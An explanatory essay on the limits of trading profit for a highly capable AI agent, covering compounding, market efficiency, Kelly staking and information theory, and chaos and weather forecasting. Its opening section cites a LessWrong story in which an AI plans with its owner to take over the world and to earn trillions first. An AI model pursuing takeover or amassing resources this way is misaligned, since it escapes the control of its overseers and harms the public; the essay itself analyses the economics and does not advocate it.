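# Can a highly capable agent profit without limit in financial markets? The limits of prediction

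## What unlimited profit would require

In financial markets, people trade claims to uncertain future payments, such as shares, bonds and bets on events. A claim's value depends on future events, so a trader who forecasts better than everyone else can profit by buying underpriced claims and selling overpriced ones. Economists have asked since at least 1900 how much anyone can profit this way. Writers on artificial intelligence ask whether a machine that forecasts far better than any person could use its forecasts to make any amount of money.

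One such claim appears in the comments on *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World*, a short story on the forum LessWrong in which an AI and its owner plan a takeover. The AI tells its owner that the stock market is "not that inefficient" and that their bankroll is small, and it proposes to earn its first trillions by writing software, contracts and media instead. One reader thought this underrated the potential of trading. An artificial general intelligence (a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) could potentially make 2% a day, the reader argued, by combining many sources of information and anticipating what other traders will do. The story's author agreed for a small account, but expected such returns to become much harder to earn as the account grew.

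### Two per cent a day

US stock exchanges open on about 252 days a year. An investor who gains 2% on each of those days and reinvests everything multiplies their money by 1.02^252, or about 147, in a year. Their money doubles every 35 trading days.

| Time at 2% a day | Value of an initial $1 million |
| --- | --- |
| 1 year | $147 million |
| 2 years | $21.6 billion |
| 3 years | $3.2 trillion |
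| 4 years | about $470 trillion |

The size of the starting stake hardly matters. A trader who starts with $1,000 reaches each of these sums 349 trading days later, which is less than a year and a half.

The amount in the last row exceeds the total value of the world's share markets. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New WFE Data* (2026) puts that value at $151.94 trillion at the end of 2025. More recently, IANS's *India's share in global market cap rises to one-year high* (2026), a news-agency report on research by the broker Motilal Oswal, put the US market at $79.7 trillion, or 50.1% of the world total, which implies a total of about $159 trillion. The account would pass that on day 954, before the end of the fourth year. Including bonds would delay this by only 35 trading days, since SIFMA (2026), the US securities industry's trade association, counted $157.8 trillion of shares and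 $160.7 trillion of bonds worldwide in 2025.

The daily profit would become a problem earlier. At the end of the third year, 2% of the account would be about $63 billion. Share trading on Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange totaled about $7.5 trillion in April 2026, or $357 billion per trading day, according to the World Federation of Exchanges' *Equity* tables. The agent would have to make a daily profit equal to more than a sixth of the value of all the shares traded on both exchanges that day.

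This means that the daily return given by the reader on LessWrong can't hold at every account size. It doesn't refute the reader, who gave no end date.

### Three meanings of "without limit"

People who argue about unlimited profit can mean different things by it. Some mean winning every bet, which would require certainty. An agent that is right 99% of the time and bets once a day has only about an 8% chance of getting through a 252-day trading year without a loss, but it could still become very rich. Profit can also be limited for a trader who never loses. Someone who wins ten even-money bets a day, with a cap of $100 on each, makes at most $252,000 a year.

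Growth at a constant rate for ever is what the 2% claim becomes if nobody puts an end date on it. The growth rate is the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which wealth multiplies per bet. For a sure 2% a day it is ln 1.02, or 0.0198. Certainty isn't necessary here. Someone who wins 60% of even-money bets, and stakes a fifth of current wealth on one such bet each day, has a growth rate of

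0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020,

which is practically the same. So the forecasting skill behind 2% a day is not outlandish, although the information that a forecast adds to the odds does cap the rate it can support. The hard part is finding bets that grow in step with the wealth. A lower rate only postpones the problem. At 0.1% a day, a twentieth of the rate in the claim, $1 million grows by about 29% a year and reaches $159 trillion after 75 years. If the world's share markets meanwhile keep growing at 8.2% a year, as they did over the twelve months that IANS reported on, the account catches up with them after about 109 years. Any constant rate above the growth of the world's wealth ends this way, and no degree of intelligence changes that.

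An unbounded total is a much weaker requirement. It means only that cumulative profits eventually exceed any given sum. The sum has to be measured in purchasing power, since inflation alone could carry a dollar total past any number. Given endless time, a dollar a day is enough, and even shrinking profits can be. If a trader makes $1 million in the first year, half that amount in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the total has no ceiling, but it reaches only about $7.5 million after a thousand years. If the profit halves every year instead, the total never reaches $2 million. An agent could therefore profit without limit in this sense and stay smaller than an ordinary hedge fund.

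### Prices as forecasts

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and that it sells for 40 cents. Leaving aside fees, interest and any reward for bearing risk, a buyer breaks even on average if the event has a 40% chance of happening. The price therefore works as a forecast of 40%. In general,

expected gain per contract = true probability − price.

The buyer's edge is this expected gain, calculated at the offered price before the trade moves it. If the true probability is 50%, the edge is 10 cents on the 40 cents paid, an expected return of 25%, even though the buyer loses half the time.

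To profit on average, a trader has to be on the right side of the price, buying when the true probability is higher than the price implies and selling when it is lower. An accurate forecast earns nothing if the price already reflects it. Astronomers can predict the next solar eclipse with near certainty, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens on schedule would already cost almost $1. Disagreeing with the price can lose money. If a contract costs 40 cents and the event has a 30% chance of happening, a buyer who believes the chance is 60% will lose an average of 10 cents per contract. A trader can also profit with a worse forecast than the market's. If the true chance is 50%, a buyer who believes it is 90% is further from the truth than the 40-cent price is, but still gains an average of 10 cents per contract.

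Shares work in a similar way, with more possible outcomes and a longer wait. Cochrane and Moskowitz's *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance* gives the modern formula as price equals expected discounted payoff, where "discounted" means reduced for delay and risk. Suppose a drug company's share will be worth $20 if a trial succeeds and $5 if it fails. Ignoring the discount, a 40% chance of success makes the share worth 0.4 × $20 + 0.6 × $5 = $11. An agent that correctly puts the chance at 60% values the share at $14 and has an edge of $3 on each one it buys at $11. If the agent correctly puts the chance at 40%, it has no edge, however much work went into the estimate. Good news that everyone already expects does not raise the price, because tomorrow's price should change only if investors' expectations change, as Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* explains.

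An agent that thinks the price is too high can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying the same number back later to return to the lender. If the true chance of success in the example is 20%, the share is worth $8, and a short seller at $11 has an expected profit of $3 a share, less the lender's fee. *Global Securities Finance Snapshot* (Chessum, 2026) reports that securities lending brought in $8.8 billion from short sellers and other borrowers in the first half of 2026. A short seller also risks an unlimited loss, because the share price can keep rising, while a buyer can lose only the purchase price.

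Bookmakers express the same kind of forecast in odds. Decimal odds of 2.50 mean that a winning $1 bet returns $2.50, including the stake, so the implied probability is 1/2.50, or 40%. For an evenly matched tennis match, a bookmaker might offer 1.90 on each player. That implies a 52.6% chance for each, which adds up to 105.3%. The 5.3 percentage points above 100% are the bookmaker's margin. A bettor who correctly gives one player a 51% chance has a more accurate forecast than the odds but still loses money on average by betting on either player. If the player's chance is actually 55%, the expected gain from betting on that player is 0.55 × 1.90 − 1, or 4.5 cents per dollar.

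### What an efficient market already contains

Competition among traders puts information into prices. If traders see a sign of higher future value that the price does not yet include, they bid the price up until it does, as the economist John Cochrane explains in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market efficient when its prices "fully reflect" the available information, and distinguishes three forms of efficiency by how much information that covers. The weak form covers only past prices. The semi-strong form covers all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. The strong form also covers private information, including what company insiders know.

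A share's excess return is its actual return minus the return expected given its risk and a given set of information. If the price fully reflects that information, the excess return averages zero. A trading system that uses only the same information can only choose how much money to put in each share, so its average excess return is a weighted sum of zeros, which is zero however elaborate its rules are. The holder still earns the normal return for bearing risk, so owning shares can be profitable in an efficient market even though choosing among them adds no excess return on average.

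A crash that nobody could have predicted is consistent with efficiency in this sense, as Cochrane points out, but steady profits without risk would be clear evidence against it.

Fama found strong support for the weak and semi-strong forms of market efficiency, and treated the strong form as a benchmark rather than a description of real markets. Day-to-day price changes did show a slight tendency to continue in the same direction, but exploiting it took so many trades that even the lowest commissions would absorb the profit. The documented exceptions to the strong form were company insiders and the exchanges' "specialists", dealers who could see other people's unexecuted orders. Professional fund managers were not among them. Fama reviewed Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds over 1955–64, in which 89 left their investors worse off, after all charges, than a mix of the whole market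 and a riskless asset with the same risk. When Jensen added back the funds' expenses and estimated commissions, the average gap was 0.09%, so the managers as a group showed no edge even before costs.

That is good evidence about human managers sixty years ago, but weaker evidence about an agent that reasons far better than they did. Fama's definition allows for such an agent. Fama wrote that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently make better evaluations of the available information than those reflected in prices. A commenter on the LessWrong story similarly argued that efficiency means traders have used up the opportunities that current tools can exploit, and that a new tool may find others. In a second *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), Fama also called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false", because gathering information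 and trading on it cost money. The more sensible version is that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it stops being profitable. An agent with lower costs could profitably act on information beyond that point.

Showing that a trader beat the market requires a model of the normal return for the risk taken, and Fama stressed that any test of market efficiency also tests that model. A fund that makes 12% when the market makes 8% may have an edge, or may just have taken more risk. This ambiguity matters for small gains, but no plausible reward for risk multiplies money 147 times in a year.

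### From a forecast to a profit

An agent's total profit depends on a series of conditions, and failing to meet any one of them can stop it. Some of these conditions limit every possible agent, while others reflect weaknesses of present systems that better ones may overcome. The drug company's share, at $11, can illustrate all of them.

1. What the agent can know. Perhaps nothing that anyone can observe today settles whether the trial will succeed. Irreducible uncertainty is what remains after perfect use of all obtainable information, and it caps the accuracy of any forecaster.
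2. What the agent can compute. The data may settle the answer while no affordable computer can work it out before the results appear. For some questions no program could work it out at all.
3. What the price already contains. If other traders have also arrived at 60%, the share costs $14 and the forecast earns nothing.
4. How much the agent can trade. Only so many shares are on sale between $11 and $14, as another commenter on the LessWrong story objected in a similar case, and the agent's own buying pushes the price up through that range.
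5. Who is on the other side. Every purchase needs a seller. A pension fund that needs cash today may sell at $11 whatever the trial's prospects; economists call such a seller a noise trader. An insider who has seen the results will sell at $11 only if they are bad. And if an agent wins often enough for others to notice, one commenter expected, people will become afraid to trade at all except for the long term.

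## What a forecast is worth

An agent's knowledge of an outcome limits how fast it can make money by betting on it. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found the exact limit for an idealized gambler in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). The gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the public hears them. The teams are evenly matched, so other people still offer even money. If the results always arrive without error, the gambler can bet everything on each game and double the money every time.

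### The best stake

Suppose the wire's tips are right only 60% of the time. Staking everything still produces the highest average wealth, since each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. After 100 bets, the average is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times the starting sum. But the gambler loses everything unless all 100 tips are right, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^22.

Kelly therefore had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets, of which W win and L lose, starting wealth V₀ has become

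V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and dividing by N gives the average growth per bet:

(1/N) log(V/V₀) = (W/N) log(1 + f) + (L/N) log(1 − f).

Over a long series of bets, the share of wins W/N settles down to the probability of winning, p. The growth rate is therefore

G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The logarithm is used only because it is additive over repeated bets. Kelly stressed that it has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money.

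G is highest where its slope is zero, which is where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = 2p − 1. For a 60% chance of winning, this gives the one-fifth stake used earlier. If a winning $1 bet brings a profit of r dollars instead of one dollar, the best fraction is

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r,

which is the expected profit per dollar staked, divided by r. Choosing stakes this way is Kelly staking. The table shows the results at even money. With logarithms to base 2, the growth rate counts doublings per bet.

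| Chance of winning | Best stake | Doublings per bet | Growth per bet | Bets needed to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 0.5% | 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 2.0% | 34 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.119 | 8.6% | 8.4 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.919 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

For small edges, growth rises roughly with the square of the edge. The 60% bettor expects to gain 20 cents per dollar staked and the 55% bettor 10 cents, but the 60% bettor's money grows four times as fast.

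### Entropy and mutual information

The third column of the table also measures information. Kelly was building on the theory of Claude Shannon, whose *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gave engineers a way to measure how much information a message gives its receiver. Shannon was concerned with telegraph and telephone signals, but the same measure works for horse races.

Suppose eight horses are equally likely to win. Someone who knows the winner can reveal it by answering three yes-or-no questions, since each answer halves the field, from eight to four, two and one. The uncertainty about the race is therefore 3 bits. In general, learning that an outcome of probability P has happened provides log₂(1/P) bits, and entropy is the average of this over all the outcomes:

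H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x)).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event with a 60% chance of happening has almost as much, 0.97 bits, but one with a 99% chance has only 0.08 bits because its result is rarely a surprise.

A signal Y usually leaves some uncertainty about the outcome X. The average amount left is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y), and the reduction is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

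If a tip reveals only which half of an eight-horse field contains the winner, four equally likely horses remain. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the tip is worth 1 bit.

Kelly proved that at fair odds the best growth rate equals the mutual information. Fair odds return 1/P(x) dollars per dollar bet on outcome x, so each of the eight horses pays $8, including the stake. The best strategy is to spread the whole bankroll over the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the signal. If x then happens, wealth is multiplied by P(x|y)/P(x), and the average logarithm of that factor is

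G = Σ P(x,y) log₂[P(x|y)/P(x)] = H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y).

A gambler with the half-field tip puts a quarter of the money on each of the four remaining horses. Whichever wins, the gambler gets back 8 × ¼ = 2 times the bankroll, so one bit of information doubles the money. Perfect foresight is worth 3 bits and multiplies the bankroll by eight in every race. Betting on several outcomes at once follows the same rule as before. At even money, putting 60% of a bankroll on one team and 40% on the other has the same result as staking 20% on the first team and keeping the rest.

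If the odds differ from the true probabilities and the bookmaker charges no margin, even a gambler without a wire can make money, and the signal still adds exactly I(X;Y) to the growth rate. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) gives a short modern proof of this and shows that no other way of dividing the money does better.

A margin can remove most of a forecast's value. In the tennis example, the odds were 1.90 on each player and the bettor correctly gave one of them a 55% chance. With the margin, the formula gives a stake of 5% instead of 10%. Growth per bet falls by more than three quarters, from 0.5% to 0.11%.

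### A ceiling on growth

Let Y be everything that anyone could observe before the event. H(X|Y) is the irreducible uncertainty about the outcome X, measured in bits. An agent computes its forecast from its data, which can't add information about the outcome that the data lack. A more intelligent agent can get closer to the maximum growth rate that Y allows but can't exceed it.

Suppose an agent bets on a series of independent drug trials. Contracts on success cost 40 cents, contracts on failure cost 60 cents, and the best forecast possible from the evidence gives each trial a 60% chance of success. The agent's best strategy is to bet a third of its wealth on success each time, which makes its wealth grow by an average of 8.4% per trial. If the agent knew every result in advance, it would multiply its wealth by 2.5 with each success and by 1.67 with each failure, an average growth factor of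 2.13. The 0.97 bits of uncertainty in each trial account for the whole difference. The agent would need new evidence, such as early results from the trial, to capture any of it.

This ceiling applies to growth per bet, not per year. Four bets with a 55% chance of winning, made one after another at even money, add as much growth as one bet with a 60% chance. An agent that can't make its forecasts more accurate can still grow its money faster by finding more things to forecast, provided the new bets don't mostly repeat the old ones.

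Shares don't pay out like horse races, so the result needed extending. Barron and Cover, in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, did this in 1988. They considered an investor who divides money among any number of shares and restores the chosen proportions after each period. If W is the best growth rate without the signal and W(Y) the best rate with it, then

0 ≤ W(Y) − W ≤ I(X;Y).

Each bit of information can therefore at most double the investor's wealth. In a horse race at odds without a margin, it always doubles it, but in other markets the gain may be smaller. Barron and Cover gave an example in which there is no gain. One share keeps its value, while another falls to either a half or three quarters of its price with equal probability. A signal that reveals which fall is coming carries one bit, but the investor should hold only the first share in either case.

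Their model assumes that each period's returns and signal are drawn independently from the same probabilities, that the investor can't borrow or sell short, and that trading costs nothing and doesn't move prices. The independence condition matters least for the choice of strategy. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved that choosing at each step the portfolio with the highest expected logarithm of return, given all the information available, achieves the best long-run growth in any market process.

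Researchers can try to measure the bits in a trading signal. The Korea Exchange publishes daily figures on how much of each share foreign, institutional and individual investors buy and sell. Kang (2026), in *Information Propagation Across Investor Types*, used these figures to build signals for 100 large companies over 1,231 trading days. The measured mutual information between the signals and the next day's returns was zero, so a Kelly investor could not have used them to beat a riskless deposit. This result covers only one public data set at a daily interval, and someone with other data might do better.

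Such measurements tend to be too high. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (Rice, 2026) shows that when an analyst estimates mutual information from a limited number of observations of many variables, the usual formula gives a positive result even when there is no information. Adding useless variables raises the estimate further. As a test, Rice shifted US industry returns in time so that they should have had no connection. The usual formula still gave an average of 0.065 nats (about 0.09 bits), more than three times the information in a tip that is right 60% of the time. After Rice's correction, the average was almost exactly zero.

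### Overbetting

So far the gambler has known the true probabilities. A real forecaster has only estimates. Let p* be the true probabilities, q the market's and p the forecaster's. If the forecaster uses Kelly staking with p, at odds without a margin, wealth grows at the rate

g = D(p*||q) − D(p*||p).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

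D(a||b) = Σ a(x) log[a(x)/b(x)].

This measure is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a betting test for AI models, uses this form because it separates the market's error from the forecaster's. The forecaster makes money in the long run only if the market's error is larger by this measure. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where a forecaster beats the market on another common measure of accuracy and still loses with Kelly stakes.

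Overestimating a real edge can ruin a bettor. Suppose a bet pays even money and has a 55% chance of winning. The table shows what happens to bettors who set their stakes using different estimates of that chance. "Typical" wealth is the median, so half of all bettors end with more and half with less.

| Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical wealth after 500 bets, from $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
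| 52.5% | 5% | 0.38% | $65,000 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.50% | $122,000 |
| 57.5% | 15% | 0.37% | $65,000 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | $9,300 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.6% | $3 |

The bettor in the last row always backs the side that the market underprices and gains an average of 10 cents per dollar staked. In the divergence formula, the market's error is 0.005 and the bettor's is 0.021, so the growth rate is −0.016. Average wealth still rises by 3% per bet because a tiny minority of very lucky bettors become extremely rich, while almost all the others lose nearly all their money.

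Barron and Cover proved that in their model of the share market, too, an investor who believes in probabilities G when the truth is F loses at most D(F||G) of growth per period, compared with one who knows F. The bound on the value of information follows, because ignoring a signal amounts to investing on the wrong probabilities.

People also overbet when they know the odds exactly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) told their subjects that a coin came up heads 60% of the time, then gave them $25 and half an hour to bet on it. The maximum payout was $250. A player who always staked between 10% and 20% of the account on heads should have had a 95% chance of reaching it. Elm Wealth (2016), an investment firm, reported that only 21% of the players reached the maximum, while 28% went bust.

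Practitioners usually protect themselves with fractional Kelly, staking a fixed part, often half, of what the formula recommends. The bettor who believes in a 65% chance would stake 15% instead of 30%, and the typical result after 500 bets would be $65,000 instead of $3. If the forecast was right, half Kelly would still give about three quarters of the maximum growth rate. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, used fractional Kelly for this reason.

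Fractional Kelly isn't just timidity. Suppose a trader chooses among many strategies whose true edges vary, and can only estimate each edge with some error. The estimates that look best will tend to be the ones that errors have inflated, so the trader should shrink them before betting. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction of the full Kelly stake as

s²/(s² + τ²),

where s² is the variance of the true edges and τ² the variance of the estimation errors. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half, and staking full Kelly on the unshrunk estimates produces no expected growth at all. If the typical error is half as large as the typical variation in true edges, the fraction rises to 80%. A better forecaster therefore gains twice, by finding larger edges and by being able to stake more on them safely.

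Under full Kelly betting, wealth swings widely even when the estimates are perfect. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, repeated 1,000 times. Every bet had an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar, with odds ranging from even money to 5–1, and each run started with $1,000.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
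| --- | --- | --- |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that ended ahead | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing against the idea that everyone with a long horizon should bet this way. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, a reprint of a 1971 article, accepts that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer over a long enough series of bets. That doesn't make Kelly staking the best choice for someone with other tastes for risk. Economists describe such tastes with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that people choose the bet with the highest average utility. Very unlikely outcomes can dominate that average if they are good or bad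 enough.

In the same 60% bet at even money, someone whose utility is proportional to wealth should stake everything each time, despite almost certain ruin. Someone whose utility is −1/wealth, and who therefore suffers badly from large losses, should stake 10.1%. Neither should move toward Kelly's 20% as the number of bets grows.

Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, connect the two sides by showing that a long-horizon investor with this kind of utility chooses the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities, which is optimistic if the investor is bold and pessimistic if the investor is cautious. The cautious bettor's 10.1% is what Kelly staking would recommend to someone who thought the chance of winning was about 55%. They also find that a perfect forecast of how often good and bad periods will occur adds nothing to such an investor's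 long-run growth, as measured by expected utility. This doesn't contradict Kelly, because his gambler learns the result of each game from the wire, not just the overall frequency.

Ziemba, who corresponded with Samuelson about the objections, concedes that they are correct in theory but thinks they sharpen the case for Kelly staking rather than defeat it. He draws on the economist Harry Markowitz. With probability one, the Kelly investor will from some point on stay ahead of an investor with a different fixed portfolio, and Markowitz thought it reasonable to call that doing better in the long run. He added that Kelly staking need not be the right choice for a person with a finite life and bills to pay.

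After 100 even-money bets, each with a 55% chance of winning, a Kelly bettor still has about a 31% chance of being behind. It takes about 1,100 bets to bring that down to 5%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* likewise found that the wait for superior performance is moderate when the risks are low but can be very long for risky ventures.

I think Samuelson's point is right, but it concerns what an agent should want, and does not raise the ceiling on growth.

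An agent that stakes more than the Kelly amount can raise its average wealth, but its typical growth falls and its wealth is concentrated in increasingly rare outcomes. Other risk preferences can remove the compounding. Rice considers an investor who risks the same number of dollars however rich they become. For that investor, a signal is worth a fixed sum rather than a rate of growth. The sum equals the mutual information (in nats) divided by a measure of risk aversion.

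### Bets of any size

Kelly's gambler can always bet any amount "at the original odds". With perfect foresight of the eight-horse race, $1,000 becomes $1.07 trillion after ten races, assuming that someone will pay the winnings. Kelly noted that the result depends on reinvesting the winnings. He described a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week, and who should therefore choose the bet with the highest expected profit each week.

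At a racetrack that pools the bets, the winners' profits come from the losers' stakes, so nobody can win more than the other bettors have put in. Large bets also worsen the bettor's own odds. Kelly pointed out that extra money on an underrated horse lowers its payout, and he thought the same thing probably happens in the stock market.

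## Physical limits on foresight: chaos and imperfect measurement

Kelly's gambler receives the results over a wire. An agent without one has to predict the future from measurements of the present, and every measurement contains some error. These errors often matter little, and astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead even though they know the Moon's position only approximately. But in a chaotic system, errors grow so fast that even an enormous improvement in measurement lets an agent forecast only slightly further ahead.

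### How errors grow

Suppose two copies of a system follow exactly the same rules but start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance grows on average by a constant factor per unit of time, at least while it is small:

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt).

The rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A forecaster who measures the starting point with an error of δ₀ is in effect following the wrong copy. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

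T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

When small errors grow exponentially at rate λ, measuring k times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by ln(k)/λ, however precise the measurement already was. If errors grew only in proportion to time, measuring a thousand times more precisely would make the horizon roughly a thousand times as long.

Guinn (2020) tested this in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* using one of the simplest chaotic rules, in which each value is the square of the previous one minus 1.9. With a starting value of 0.5 and an error of one ten-billionth, the forecast held for 49 steps before it was off by more than half. A measurement a million times finer extended that to 74 steps, so each tenfold improvement added about four steps. If the values are positions in meters, the original error is about the width of an atom. Shrinking it to the Planck length, which Guinn takes as the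 smallest distance anyone could ever measure, improves precision by a factor of about 6 × 10^24 but makes the forecast last only 3.14 times as long.

### Twelve bounces

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger analyzed a more concrete example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. In his simplified game of pinball, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm.

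Suppose the ball's path misses the center of a disk by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path therefore changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the mirror image of the angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is off by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has become at least

2L dθ = (2L/R) × (1/cos θ) × db ≥ (2L/R) db.

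With these measurements, 2L/R is 5. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so λ is at least ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^−10 meters, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and by then the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
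| 10^−10 meters (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10^−13 meters | 16.2 |
| 10^−17 meters | 21.9 |

The same calculation can be done in bits. Locating the ball to within an atom's width, relative to the size of a 2 cm disk, takes about 28 bits of information, and each bounce uses up 2.3 of them. After about 12 bounces, the agent has no information left about where the ball will go next, so it can't grow its money by betting on the ball at fair odds, however long it thinks.

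AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the limit of precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle allows much greater precision for something as heavy as a pinball. It restricts the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, and for an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, the best compromise between the two is an error of about 10^−17 meters. Vibration would keep any real measurement far from that precision. The exact limit is debatable, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because even an agent with ten million times the precision AI Impacts assumes could predict only ten more bounces.

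### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Many people trade on the weather, and scientists have measured its predictability more thoroughly than that of any other chaotic system. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a set of three chaotic equations. As with the pinball, a forecaster can always get a longer forecast from them by making the initial error small enough.

Lorenz suspected in 1969 that the real atmosphere is worse. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes captures smaller motions, but if errors in those motions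 grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and the total is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The λ in the horizon formula rises as the error shrinks. Further gains in precision then extend the forecast by less and less, and no amount of precision extends it beyond a fixed date. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect and adds that nobody knows whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property.

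Experiments with weather models point to a similar limit. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the main European model repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. Forecasts of large weather patterns were useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier. Cutting the initial errors to a tenth of their present size added at most 5 days. Even with these smaller errors, the 15-day forecasts for early January 2016 differed drastically. Northern Europe was unusually cold, but one run predicted slightly warmer weather than normal there and extreme cold over the United States. Craig and Selz also estimate that the limit is about one week beyond present forecasts.

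These experiments compare runs of the same model, so they measure how fast errors grow in the model. The real atmosphere could be more predictable than the model.

### What machine-learning models have shown

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For each of 732 times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the recorded state of the atmosphere until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjustments, which were about as large as the usual errors in such records, cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 of the cases, which they computed with greater numerical precision, the forecasts kept useful skill for 27.5 days.

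A trader couldn't have used this method, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. It might show that a good enough starting point exists, which Lorenz's argument would rule out. But the adjustments could also have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting points to a different network, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on that day.

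Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting point alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost the same as the 79% from adjusting the starting point. Adjusting the model separately for each day cut it by 87%. A model with this much freedom can fit one particular sequence of weather without getting any closer to the truth.

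Such networks may not be able to test the limit at all. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the networks lack the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends, and traced this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The networks learn the average effect of these motions without the errors that come with them, which also helps to explain why they forecast so well. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The hourly version, which had learned from more detailed data, showed something like one, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backward, and these stayed accurate for 6.5 days into the past, which should be practically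 impossible in the real atmosphere because friction and mixing destroy information.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, but the models poorly reproduced the errors' fast initial growth.

Vonich and Hakim offered a different reading in 2025. If networks forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect, small errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz thought. This is possible, but no one has yet produced a month-long forecast of daily weather without already knowing what happened, and two weeks remains the best estimate of the limit.

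### Weather in prices

Chen and colleagues note that the energy and agriculture industries plan around weather forecasts. Cold weather raises demand for heating fuel, and drought at the wrong time shrinks a harvest, so a trader who knows the weather early has some information about the price of gas or wheat.

Suppose a gas contract will be worth $4 if a certain week is cold and $3 if it is mild, and that 30% of such weeks have been cold in the past. Four weeks ahead, nobody can predict the weather much better than this record does, so the contract costs $3.30. Twelve days ahead, most traders' forecasts still add little, but an agent with much better measurements might correctly see a 60% chance of cold and value the contract at $3.60, an edge of 30 cents. A week ahead, everyone can read a good public forecast, and most of the edge is gone.

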